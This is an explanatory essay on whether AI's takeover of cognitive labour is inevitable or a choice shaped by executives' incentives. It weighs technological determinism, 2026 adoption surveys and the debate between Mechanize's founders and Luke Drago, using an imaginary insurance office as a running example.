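# Is AI adoption inevitable, or a choice shaped by executives' incentives to replace cognitive labour?

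## What would it mean for AI adoption to be inevitable?

AI adoption is the use of AI systems in an organisation's work, as distinct from their invention. Much of the argument about it concerns cognitive labour, paid work that people do mainly by thinking, writing, analysing or deciding, such as drafting contracts or assessing insurance claims. One side holds that machines will take over this work regardless of what anyone now prefers, because the technology is achievable and competitors will use it. The other side argues that firms and governments decide whether to use AI, how to use it and who bears the losses, and that chief executives have their own reasons to prefer replacing staff.

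To call an outcome inevitable is to say that it will happen whatever people now choose. In an essay republished by Stuff, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston lists some typical claims of this kind: that firms will fall behind if they do not build generative AI into their operations, that students will struggle to find jobs if they do not learn to use it, and that a country will be at a disadvantage against China and Russia if it does not invest heavily in AI weapons. Strictly, these are warnings about the consequences of abstaining, not claims that nobody can abstain. Severe enough consequences may in effect leave no choice, but that needs an argument, which will depend on the outcome in question.

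### Four claims that often travel together

The statement that AI will take over cognitive work can contain any of these:

- **Invention:** someone will build AI of a given ability.
- **Use:** organisations will use it widely.
- **Replacement:** they will use it to do without people rather than to assist them.
- **Gains:** the benefits will go mainly to the owners of firms.

In an imaginary insurance office, 100 handlers settle 1,000 cases a day. A handler reads the file, checks that the policy covers the loss, estimates the damage, looks for signs of fraud, talks to the customer and decides what to pay. A software company then produces a system that reads files and checks cover as well as a person does, two tasks that take up 60% of the handlers' time. The invention claim is now true, and the use claim becomes true in this office once it buys the system.

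The manager still has a choice. She can hold the volume at 1,000 cases a day and cut the staff to 40. She can keep all 100 people and settle 2,500 cases a day, if the insurer can find the customers. Or she can keep both the staff and the volume, and put the spare hours into disputed cases and fraud, which the office used to skimp on. The software is the same under all three options, but the replacement claim is true only under the first.

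The staffing decision also doesn't determine who gains. If rival insurers buy the same system, competition may lead them to pass much of the savings on wages to customers as lower premiums. But if 100 handlers settle two and a half times as many cases for the same pay, the owners may collect nearly all of the benefit even though nobody has lost a job.

Economists analyse such cases with a task-based model, in which production consists of tasks performed by either people or machines. Automation means a machine takes over a task that a person did. Augmentation means a tool makes a person more productive at a task they still do, or lets them do new tasks. The office automates two tasks under all three of the manager's plans. If the system also flagged suspicious patterns for a handler to investigate, that would be augmentation, and one product can easily do both. The model distinguishes automating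 tasks from losing jobs, because the number of handlers also depends on how many cases come in and what other work the office finds for them.

Politicians and commentators often accept some of the four claims and dispute the rest. In a video lecture of October 2025, the US senator Bernie Sanders said that everybody agrees AI and robotics will transform the country, but that people strongly disagree about who will benefit and who will be hurt. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises him for describing AI as an independent force that acts on Americans. The criticism seems half right. Sanders does treat invention and use as settled, but his remedies, such as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, make sense only if the distribution of the gains is still open.

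### The counterfactual test

An outcome is inevitable to the extent that it would still happen if the people involved chose differently. The answer depends on whose choices we imagine changing. Suppose the manager had refused the software and the insurer had promptly hired someone who would buy it. Adoption would have happened despite her refusal, but a decision by the insurer's board, or a law requiring a person to decide every case, might have prevented it. The period also matters, because a twenty-year delay that a historian might consider minor would let a 50-year-old handler keep her job until retirement.

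People have at least four different things in mind when they call an outcome inevitable, and the test treats them differently.

Technical necessity is the most demanding kind of inevitability. It applies when the facts of nature and the state of knowledge allow only one route, or one order of steps. Jet engines, for example, had to wait for alloys that could withstand the heat, whatever anybody wanted. Technical necessity can determine what people are able to build and roughly when, but it does little to determine how many claims handlers an insurer employs.

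Under competitive selection, those who decline a technology lose customers, capital or wars to those who adopt it. A single competitor's refusal doesn't prevent adoption, but a joint refusal by all of them might. Whether adoption is inevitable therefore depends heavily on whether competitors can make and enforce an agreement to refuse, or whether a government can impose one.

Momentum builds up once an organisation or a society has invested in a system, trained people to run it and arranged other things around it. Different choices at the start would have changed the outcome, and later choices still could, but changing course becomes increasingly hard. For example, an insurer that has dismissed most of its claims handlers cannot quickly regain their experience. A related idea is path dependence, in which early events, even small ones, determine which of several workable technologies wins.

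In the last sense, "inevitable" means only "very likely". A forecaster may be 95% sure that a parliament will pass its budget, but the budget passes only because members vote for it. Similarly, a confident forecast that insurers will automate may only be a forecast of what insurers will choose. This sense fails the counterfactual test completely, but people still use it in ordinary speech.

### Technological determinism from Marx to Dafoe

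Scholars were debating a more general version of this question long before AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to a remark Karl Marx made in 1847.

In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and he paired the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. Read alone, the line implies that the machine determines the whole social order, including who gets rich. But just before it, Marx insists that people produce their social relations as much as they produce linen, and soon afterwards he mocks economists for treating the economic relations of their own day as eternal natural laws. The history also complicates his example. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, cites work by the historian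 Marc Bloch which suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills gave them a better means of extracting dues. If Bloch is right, the lords chose which mill to favour based on their own interests.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) tested the remark in parts, asking first whether technology develops in a fixed order. He thought that it does, and that no society could reach the hydroelectric plant before mastering the steam-mill. He offered three kinds of evidence. The first was multiple invention, in which different people independently make the same invention at about the same time. (The AI start-up Mechanize cites the same phenomenon in its essay arguing that full automation cannot be avoided.) The second was that technology makes few leaps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. The third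 was that scientists can often predict in broad terms what will be possible decades ahead.

Heilbroner attributed these patterns to limits on what societies knew and what they were able to make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who built steam engines for industry in the eighteenth century, still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder, and a steam-powered economy wasn't possible until there was a metal-working industry. Heilbroner acknowledged that he had not proved his thesis. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he applied the thesis only to societies that want to develop productive technology.

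Heilbroner was more guarded about whether machines dictate the shape of society. He argued that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce. The steam-mill, for example, needed operatives who came to the factory and kept its hours. But he also quoted a warning against the popular idea that the typewriter brought women into offices, because Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Labour-saving machines do not catch on where labour is cheap. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and then England, but failed in both for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Even the design of a machine has to allow for what workers know and what they cost. Heilbroner settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He could not say whether the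 computer would bring the capitalist or the commissar, only that it would bring the technician and the bureaucrat. In terms of the four claims, he was fairly confident about invention, thought use depended on wages and institutions, and left the gains open.

Heilbroner added that determinism belongs to a particular period. In a market economy, new techniques spread through many separate decisions about cost. Nobody decides for society as a whole, so technical change feels like an impersonal force. He expected it to keep feeling that way until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

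In the 1980s sociologists challenged the idea that technology develops along a single line. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle as an example. Cyclists in the 1880s saw many serious rivals, including the Xtraordinary, the Facile and the Club Safety, although in hindsight the bicycle seems to have developed directly from the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to the modern machine. Some of these safer high-wheelers sold commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which hindsight puts on the main line of descent, failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker described development as alternating variation and selection. They argued that selection depends on social groups, because a feature of a machine is a problem only if some group has a problem with it. Women were one such group, since convention kept them off the high-wheeler. In 1885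 a magazine told one young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if it was her only way of getting to church. Opponents of cycling, who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels, were another relevant group.

The same analysis applies to the insurance office, where a system that a vendor designs to cut the manager's wage bill will differ from one designed to clear the handlers' backlog. But the bicycle case is evidence only about the form a technology takes. It gives no reason to think that late Victorian Europe could have ended up without the bicycle, and Pinch and Bijker themselves called their field embryonic.

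The historian Thomas Hughes's work on electric power partly supports both the case for inevitability and the case for choice. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his 1983 book as arguing that the course of a technology depends on social pulls and constraints as well as on what the science and materials make possible. Hughes also introduced the term "technological momentum" to describe how large systems become hard to redirect once established. On this view, people have the most influence early on, when they also know least about where a system will lead.

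By then determinism had few academic defenders. Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recalled in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that his doctoral department at Cornell dismissed it as a straw man. He thought the department was missing something. Scholars who study particular decisions tend to find human choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no one chose. Dafoe compared the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but cannot explain why. Colleagues would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, though they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

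In 2015, Dafoe proposed military and economic competition as the mechanism. Many groups can ignore a new technology until one group gains an advantage by using it. In time the others must either copy that group or lose resources to it, so the technology spreads even if most people would have preferred to live without it. In Dafoe's phrase, technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Organisations often adopt a technology because they foresee defeat without it, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another.

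Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, its rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and about fifteen years of upheaval ended in rapid modernisation. The Japanese had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left them alone. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue from a broader, systematic comparison that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders readier to pass policies that speed adoption. In their account, this pressure changes the pace of adoption by influencing leaders' decisions.

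It is debatable how much of this applies to an insurance office. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot, and an insurer faces only economic competition. Insurers also compete under laws that bind all of them, whereas no authority stood above Japan and the American navy. And competition favours whatever gives a firm an advantage, which need not be replacing staff. If 100 handlers with good software settle cases as cheaply and as well as 40 handlers with more automation, neither office has a competitive advantage. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a strong reason to expect wide use of any AI that makes firms more productive, but it supports the replacement claim only if doing without people is the more profitable way to use that AI.

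Expectations alone can create some of the pressure to adopt AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, will transform society. They find that the two camps disagree mostly about the philosophy of technological change and much less about the technology, and that belief in the transformation creates competitive pressure to move first. If insurers automate mainly because each expects the others to, the industry would still automate if any one of them changed its mind, but perhaps not if all of them did.

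## How widely is AI used at work, and who decides?

Estimates of AI adoption in 2026 range from a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten, largely because researchers ask different people different questions.

The US Census Bureau, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, gets the lowest figure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported in December that 25.0% of establishments had done so, and more than 60% in computing and publishing. The bureau counts a three-person bakery the same as a thousand-person office, and large employers use AI more. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, only 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but they accounted for 32% of employment. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used "in producing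 goods or services", whereas it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new wording doesn't explain the latest rise, though, because the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to May, all on the new question.

Employees report more use than businesses do. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of poll results that Gallup updates, reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was higher in technology (44%) and finance (29%).

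Measures of working time give a better idea of how heavily workers use AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45% of workers in a national tracker used generative AI at work in May 2026, but that it took up only 6.3% of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2% of them. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), based on a summer survey of 38,375 adults, found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

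The highest figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 respondents, who worked at all levels of their organisations, said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. An insurer would count if its marketing team regularly drafted slogans with a chatbot, even if its claims handlers never used it. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. This is a share of respondents, though it is often taken as a share of companies, and some respondents were junior staff who may have little idea what drives their employer's profit.

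### What the executives said about productivity

The often repeated finding that about 90% of executives see no productivity gain from AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). They surveyed senior executives, mostly finance directors and chief executives, at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys and a university ran the Australian one. Recruiters phoned the American and British executives to confirm their identities, which makes the sample better than those in most online polls of executives.

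The researchers asked executives whether using AI had raised or lowered their firm's sales per employee, measured by volume, during the previous three years. The five possible answers ranged from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. On average, 89% chose no impact, and the share ranged from 79% in Australia to 91% in the United States and Germany. Most of the others reported a gain, and the researchers estimated the average effect at 0.29% over the three years.

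This is good evidence that AI had not transformed the typical firm by January 2026, but the question would miss some real benefits. In the imaginary insurance office, sales per employee would rise if 40 handlers did the work of 100, or if 100 handlers settled two and a half times as many cases, but not if the manager kept both the staff and the volume and put the spare hours into disputed cases, even if customers got much better service. An executive would also struggle to separate a half-percent gain from everything else that affects sales over three years. And for most of that period, the available tools were far weaker than those of late 2026. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years.

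They also reported AI adoption at 78% of US firms, weighted by employment, against 32% in the Census Bureau's figures for roughly the same months. The gap probably arises partly because they ticked items on a list, which included robotics and machine learning for data processing as well as chatbots. Someone who wouldn't think of a ten-year-old forecasting program as "AI" may still tick a box that covers it.

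### Why use lags behind capability

AI systems' abilities have grown much faster than any of these figures. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tracks models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

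The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its strongest generally available model and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, which it recommends for most knowledge work (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

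Comparing these scores with the executive survey exaggerates the gap, because the best agent could complete about one freelance project in forty when the executives answered. But later surveys still show a gap. The top score on the index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the Census share rose from 18% to 25% and McKinsey's profit figure did not change.

The scores themselves are part of the explanation. If an insurer can't tell in advance which half of the long tasks a model will fail, it has to pay someone to check all of them. Checking may take nearly as long as doing the work, and it can't stop until the model is reliable as well as capable. Distrust of AI is therefore often a sensible response to its error rate.

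About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of running costs. Michael Chui, one of the consultants behind the survey, says that the price of each unit of text a model processes has fallen but that companies' consumption has risen even faster. Cost seems to limit heavy users more than it deters others from adopting AI, since 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the coming year.

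Reorganisation is probably the larger obstacle. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. If a handler reads files twice as fast but a supervisor still approves every payment at the old pace, customers wait almost as long as before. Among the 6% of McKinsey's respondents who reported large profits from AI, nearly three-quarters said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work flows, compared with a quarter of the rest. That top group had only 92 people, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *The AI era has a message for every CEO* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the 1990s, when most companies treated the web as a brochure rack until a minority rebuilt their businesses around it.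 Economists call the usual pattern a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms invest in learning and rises later.

There is less evidence on data and liability. A model can't settle a claim if it can't access the policy records. Dan Adika, chief executive of the software company WalkMe, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, that in some cases firms haven't set up such access, though his company makes its money from firms that struggle with new software. Lawyers are responsible for errors in their briefs even when AI drafts them. A lawyer who spoke to Fortune (2026) had found that even AI tools built for legal research made things up, and she worried about judges sanctioning colleagues who cite false cases.

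These obstacles affect the counterfactual test differently. Firms can overcome high costs, scattered data and outdated procedures with money and time, so these mostly affect when adoption happens. But courts and legislatures set liability, and they could keep requiring a human signature long after it had become technically unnecessary.

### Does uneven adoption show that firms have a choice?

Similar firms make different choices about AI, which they shouldn't if competition left them no choice. Yotzov and colleagues compared British firms, holding constant their industry, size, age, productivity and wages. For each additional year in its directors' average age, a firm was 0.6 percentage points less likely to use any AI, so a ten-year difference corresponds to a gap of about six points. Directors' age has no obvious bearing on whether AI would be profitable, so the result looks like a sign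 of personal discretion. It could still reflect something the researchers didn't measure, such as older directors running firms with older customers.

Even where firms are free to decide whether to use AI, that freedom may not last. The share of British firms using some form of AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, and the share of British executives who never used it fell from 45% to 25%. Bloom (2026), one of the survey's co-authors, considers this fast compared with the adoption of other technologies. While adoption is still under way, differences between similar firms don't show whether the holdouts can refuse for good or are merely late. If the holdouts keep their customers and profits for a decade, they had a choice, but if they lose business to firms that use AI, then Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces a technology on the unwilling, is at work.

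So far that pressure has been weak. Most executives reported no effect on productivity, and most of McKinsey's respondents saw none on profit, so few of the firms that waited can have lost much. Firms have largely been adopting AI without a measured return, which supports Fisher and Severini's suggestion that expecting a transformation creates competitive pressure of its own. The expectation may still be right, and a model that completes 41% of freelance projects could give its users a much larger advantage than the models of 2025 did.

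### Employees, managers and mandates

Employees often started using AI before their employers had decided anything. Lichtenberg cites a 2025 MIT study which found staff using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks at more than 90% of companies, often without approval, when only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of individuals using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025, while the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI accounted for only 32% of employment. Even if everyone at those firms used it, about 9% of workers would still be using AI at employers that reported none. This figure is rough because the two surveys don't cover exactly the same people or periods, but it must be common for workers to use AI without being asked to.

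This counts against the view that executives are simply imposing AI on an unwilling workforce. But a handler who pastes a long letter into a chatbot is using it to help with her own work, and she will probably keep the time she saves. She can't decide that 40 people will do the work of 100, so her choice is relevant to claims about AI use but hardly at all to claims about replacement.

Pressure from executives to use AI has grown since. Nolan writes that companies have moved from letting staff experiment to requiring them to use particular tools and show results, and names Meta, Amazon, Salesforce and Microsoft among those that mandate or monitor use. Citing media reports, Nolan says that Meta's performance reviews can track how many lines of code an engineer wrote with AI, and that Amazon's managers have dashboards showing each person's AI use, data that counts towards promotion. All four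 companies sell AI products, so they have a reason to show customers that their own staff rely on those products.

Some chief executives have put the pressure in the form of a forecast. Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr, warned his staff in a company-wide memo in 2025 that "AI is coming for your jobs", and for his own as well. As a statement about technology this may be right. As a statement about Fiverr it leaves out that Kaufman has a large say in how many people work there. Chief executives feel pressure themselves: in a Harris Poll that Nolan cites, 79% of American ones thought they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to show measurable gains from AI. (What they stand to earn by replacing staff is a separate matter.)

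Not every executive wants to force staff to use AI. Greg Hart, chief executive of the online learning company Coursera, argues that a firm that does so may hit its short-term targets but fail to become more adaptable. Coursera holds monthly sessions where employees volunteer to share what has worked for them.

Most workplaces, though, have given staff neither a mandate nor much of a plan. In August 2026, 26% of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Direct managers seem to matter more. In organisations with AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Part of this correlation may arise because managers come to support a tool that their teams already like. Gallup also sells workplace advice to employers.

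Evidence that staff avoid AI tools is weaker than the headlines imply. The best-known survey, of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, was paid for by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. WalkMe sells software meant to get staff using the tools their employers have bought, so it benefits from a finding of widespread avoidance. The survey found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done a task by hand in the past 30 days, and that another 33% hadn't used AI at all. Fortune reported this in a headline as 80% who "outright refuse adoption mandates". But the 54% would include someone who used AI every day and skipped it once, and WalkMe itself describes the non-users as people their employers haven't reached rather than as resisters.

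Gallup's figures are more modest and more believable. Among employees who have AI tools at work but don't use them, 46% say they prefer to keep working the way they do now, Fortune reports. Many employers allow this choice for now, but how long it lasts depends on the form of the tool. A claims handler can ignore a chatbot in a browser tab, but not a system that reads and sorts every claim before it reaches her.

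## What is the argument that full automation cannot be avoided?

Most employers still leave staff some choice over how they use AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that this choice is temporary, and that nobody can stop machines from eventually taking over virtually every job. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They gain if readers believe them, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't make the argument wrong.

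Developers appear to have a choice between agents, which do whole jobs by themselves, and tools, which help people do their jobs. Barnett and colleagues call this a false choice. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

1. Inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. Once the necessary knowledge and materials exist, several people tend to reach the same invention independently, so one person's refusal doesn't prevent it.
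2. Isolated societies converge on the same technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Bans fail where a technology gives a large and quick advantage that nothing else offers. Governments may delay or regulate such a technology, but they can't forgo it.
4. Agents that replace people outcompete tools that assist them, because a tool still needs a person to use it.

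If all four are true, someone will build agents that can do almost any job, and countries and companies that decline to use them will fall behind. The only choice left is whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

This claim is more careful than the essay's title implies. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order, and they accept that AI will mostly assist people while its abilities are limited. They predict the eventual outcome but give no date. Their premises support different parts of that prediction. The history of inventors and isolated societies is evidence about whether someone will invent such agents, and the failed bans are evidence about whether people can refuse to use them. Only the comparison with tools is about replacing staff.

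### How often do inventors arrive together?

Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the late 1930s. Barnett and colleagues cite both cases, along with the training of GPT-4. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

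*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025), an article for the newsletter Construction Physics, reports that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented about 150 such cases in 1922, and that Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's conclusion that it is discoveries made only once that need a special explanation, and that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to be one person's work.

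A list of examples can't show how common the pattern is, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. Potter therefore began with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, took the roughly 190 that date from 1800 to 1970, and looked for rival efforts behind each one. He counted three kinds:

- **Descriptions** of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs went to file its own.
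- **Serious attempts** to build the thing, even if they failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.
- **Successes or near-successes**, such as the two jet engines.

Potter found a rival effort of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55%), and a second success or near-success for 72 (38%). Neither figure varied much between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. He often had to judge whether efforts were independent, since some apparent rivals had copied each other's work. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have worked out vulcanisation from a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

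The timeline includes only inventions that changed history, and ordinary research looks very different. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates from several studies that about 2–3% of scientific papers have a simultaneous rival. If a researcher drops an idea and someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. But more people work on problems that look important. At 10% a year, a figure Clancy uses as an illustration, the chance that the idea is still missing falls to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly secure, but that the positions of "the branches and twigs" are not.

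AI that can do office work clearly belongs to the trunk, because its value is obvious in advance and several rich companies are trying to build it. If Mechanize closed tomorrow, others would carry on. Barnett and colleagues' premise therefore holds for the case they care about, even if it fails for most papers and patents.

### What simultaneous invention leaves open

When two people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, it shows that neither of them was indispensable. It doesn't show whether a society that wasn't looking for the invention would have produced it, because both inventors usually lived in societies that were. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention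 to the problem. Funding, prices and laws all affect what investigators pay attention to.

Wars have provided a rough test of determinism by cutting scientists off from one another. One study that Clancy reviews compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides in the First World War, and found that their subjects drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. When the Iron Curtain fell, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, because Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. A determinist can fairly reply that these were specialised results, and Clancy doubts that the separation did much harm to mathematics as a whole.

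The telephone is perhaps the most famous case of simultaneous invention, and it shows how much can remain unsettled in such cases. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day, 14 February 1876. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) describes two designs that both passed a varying current through an electromagnet, which moved a diaphragm in Gray's receiver and a metal reed in Bell's. The invention was plainly near, yet Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's work, spent millions of dollars fighting over who would profit from it, until the dispute ended in Bell's favour in 1879. Nobody could have predicted that result from the state of electrical knowledge, let alone what a call would cost or who could afford one.

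The determinist's best answer is that such differences disappear with time. Later engineers kept whatever worked best, so it no longer matters whether the first receiver had a reed or a diaphragm. This argument is persuasive when one option is clearly better than the others, but simultaneous inventions cannot show whether replacing staff is clearly better than assisting them.

### Can talented people refuse?

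In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares the Mechanize essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided who would be saved before anyone was born. He thinks the essay excuses people from responsibility for what they build. Drago too has a product that fits his argument, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person.

Drago argues that money alone doesn't produce AI progress, because few people can advance the frontier. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta until the company reportedly added another 500 million. If such people chose to develop tools that assist workers, the technology would change direction. Drago also finds it odd that a company should need to recruit people to bring about the inevitable. Calvin preached to convert people whose fate he thought was already decided, and Marx wrote a pamphlet calling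 for a revolution he considered historically inevitable.

The charge of inconsistency is weak, because an outcome can be certain even if its date is uncertain, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to bring the date forward. The point about talent is stronger, and Merton's work supports it. He warned that if too few people work on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

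But the qualification "for a time" matters, because high pay attracts newcomers, and if one researcher refuses a job, someone else will probably take it. Models can also now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so the field may come to depend less on a few top researchers. By the counterfactual test, one researcher's refusal changes almost nothing, while most of the leading researchers could cause a real delay by refusing together, but only if they organised the refusal and kept it up.

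### Carts, llamas and the meaning of "eventually"

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions because few solutions work well. They point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities on a rectangular grid, currency, tax officials and professional armies, even though the two peoples had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

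Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on children's toys although they had no carts. Historians sometimes explain this by a lack of draft animals, but Drago notes that the Aztecs could have used handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them. He adds that Roman concrete was forgotten for nearly two thousand years, and that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state.

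The toys are a problem for the essay because they show that a society can invent something without putting it to practical use. This society had the idea, loads to move and, in places, good roads, yet it went without carts for centuries. A determinist might answer that the theory never predicted carts there, because they offered little on steep ground without strong animals. That may well be right, but it means that local conditions can make an excellent technology not worth using, and wages, laws and customers' preferences are local conditions too. A few similarities between two empires also don't establish a general rule. As with the old lists of simultaneous inventions, somebody would have to count the technologies that the two did not share.

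A determinist could instead say that the carts did come in the end. Drago objects that this makes the thesis impossible to falsify, because any missing technology could be explained by saying we haven't waited long enough. The determinist would also be confusing invention with diffusion, since the Spanish brought their carts with them. Drago makes a similar complaint about the essay's emphasis on technologies that give a decisive advantage. If we can only tell that a technology is decisive by seeing whether everyone adopts it, then everyone adopts decisive technologies by definition.

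This criticism of the essay is largely fair. Barnett and colleagues write that machines will "eventually" do virtually all jobs, and nobody now alive may be able to prove them wrong. But they could easily fix this by predicting, for example, that within ten years of agents doing a job more cheaply and at least as well as people with AI tools, most firms in that trade will use agents alone. An economist could measure the costs before anyone knew the result, and the prediction could fail. It would also be a much narrower claim than that the future is already written.

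### Why agents might outcompete tools

Barnett and colleagues imagine two ways to improve room cleaning. One is to give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm for picking up rubbish. The other is to build a humanoid robot that cleans the room alone. However good the equipment gets, each room still needs a human cleaner. But a manufacturer could make a thousand robots, which could clean a thousand rooms at once without any human cleaners.

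As a machine improves, the person who does the rest of the work accounts for more and more of the remaining delay. If the machine instantly does everything except a share *h* of the work, one person can complete at most 1/*h* times as many tasks as before. In the insurance office *h* is 40%, so the limit is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times as many cases. If software took over 95% of the work, the limit would rise to 20 times. An agent that needs no person has no such limit, because the insurer can pay for more computing power.

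A limit on output is a handicap only if someone wants the extra output. An insurer has to settle the claims its customers make, and it can't profit from settling a thousand times as many. It cares more about the cost of each case, including mistakes. Suppose a handler costs $40 an hour and checks 20 of the software's decisions in that time, so each check costs $2. If she catches a $500 mistake in one case in 100, her checks save $5 a case, and the insurer would lose $3 a case by removing her. If the software improves until she catches one such mistake in 1,000 cases, her checks save only 50 cents a case, and the insurer gains $1.50 a case by letting her go.

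So whether agents outcompete assisted workers depends on how often people still improve the result. Determinists argue that this happens less often every year, and recent evidence supports them. When Drago wrote his reply, he could say that agents were unreliable and that tools for assisting people were more useful, and Barnett and colleagues agreed about the short run. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen so much that Drago can no longer base his argument on the weakness of agents, although even the best agent still fails on most of the index's freelance projects.

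Better models also help assisted workers, however, since a claims handler can use the same model that might replace her. The relevant comparison is therefore between the model alone and the model with a person. She can still add something if she knows facts that the model can't access, if customers want to talk to a human or if the law requires someone to answer for the decision. But she may also overrule the model when it is right. For routine claims, the model alone will probably do better at some point, as the determinist expects. It is far from obvious that this will be true of "virtually every job", and a thought experiment about cleaning rooms can't establish it.

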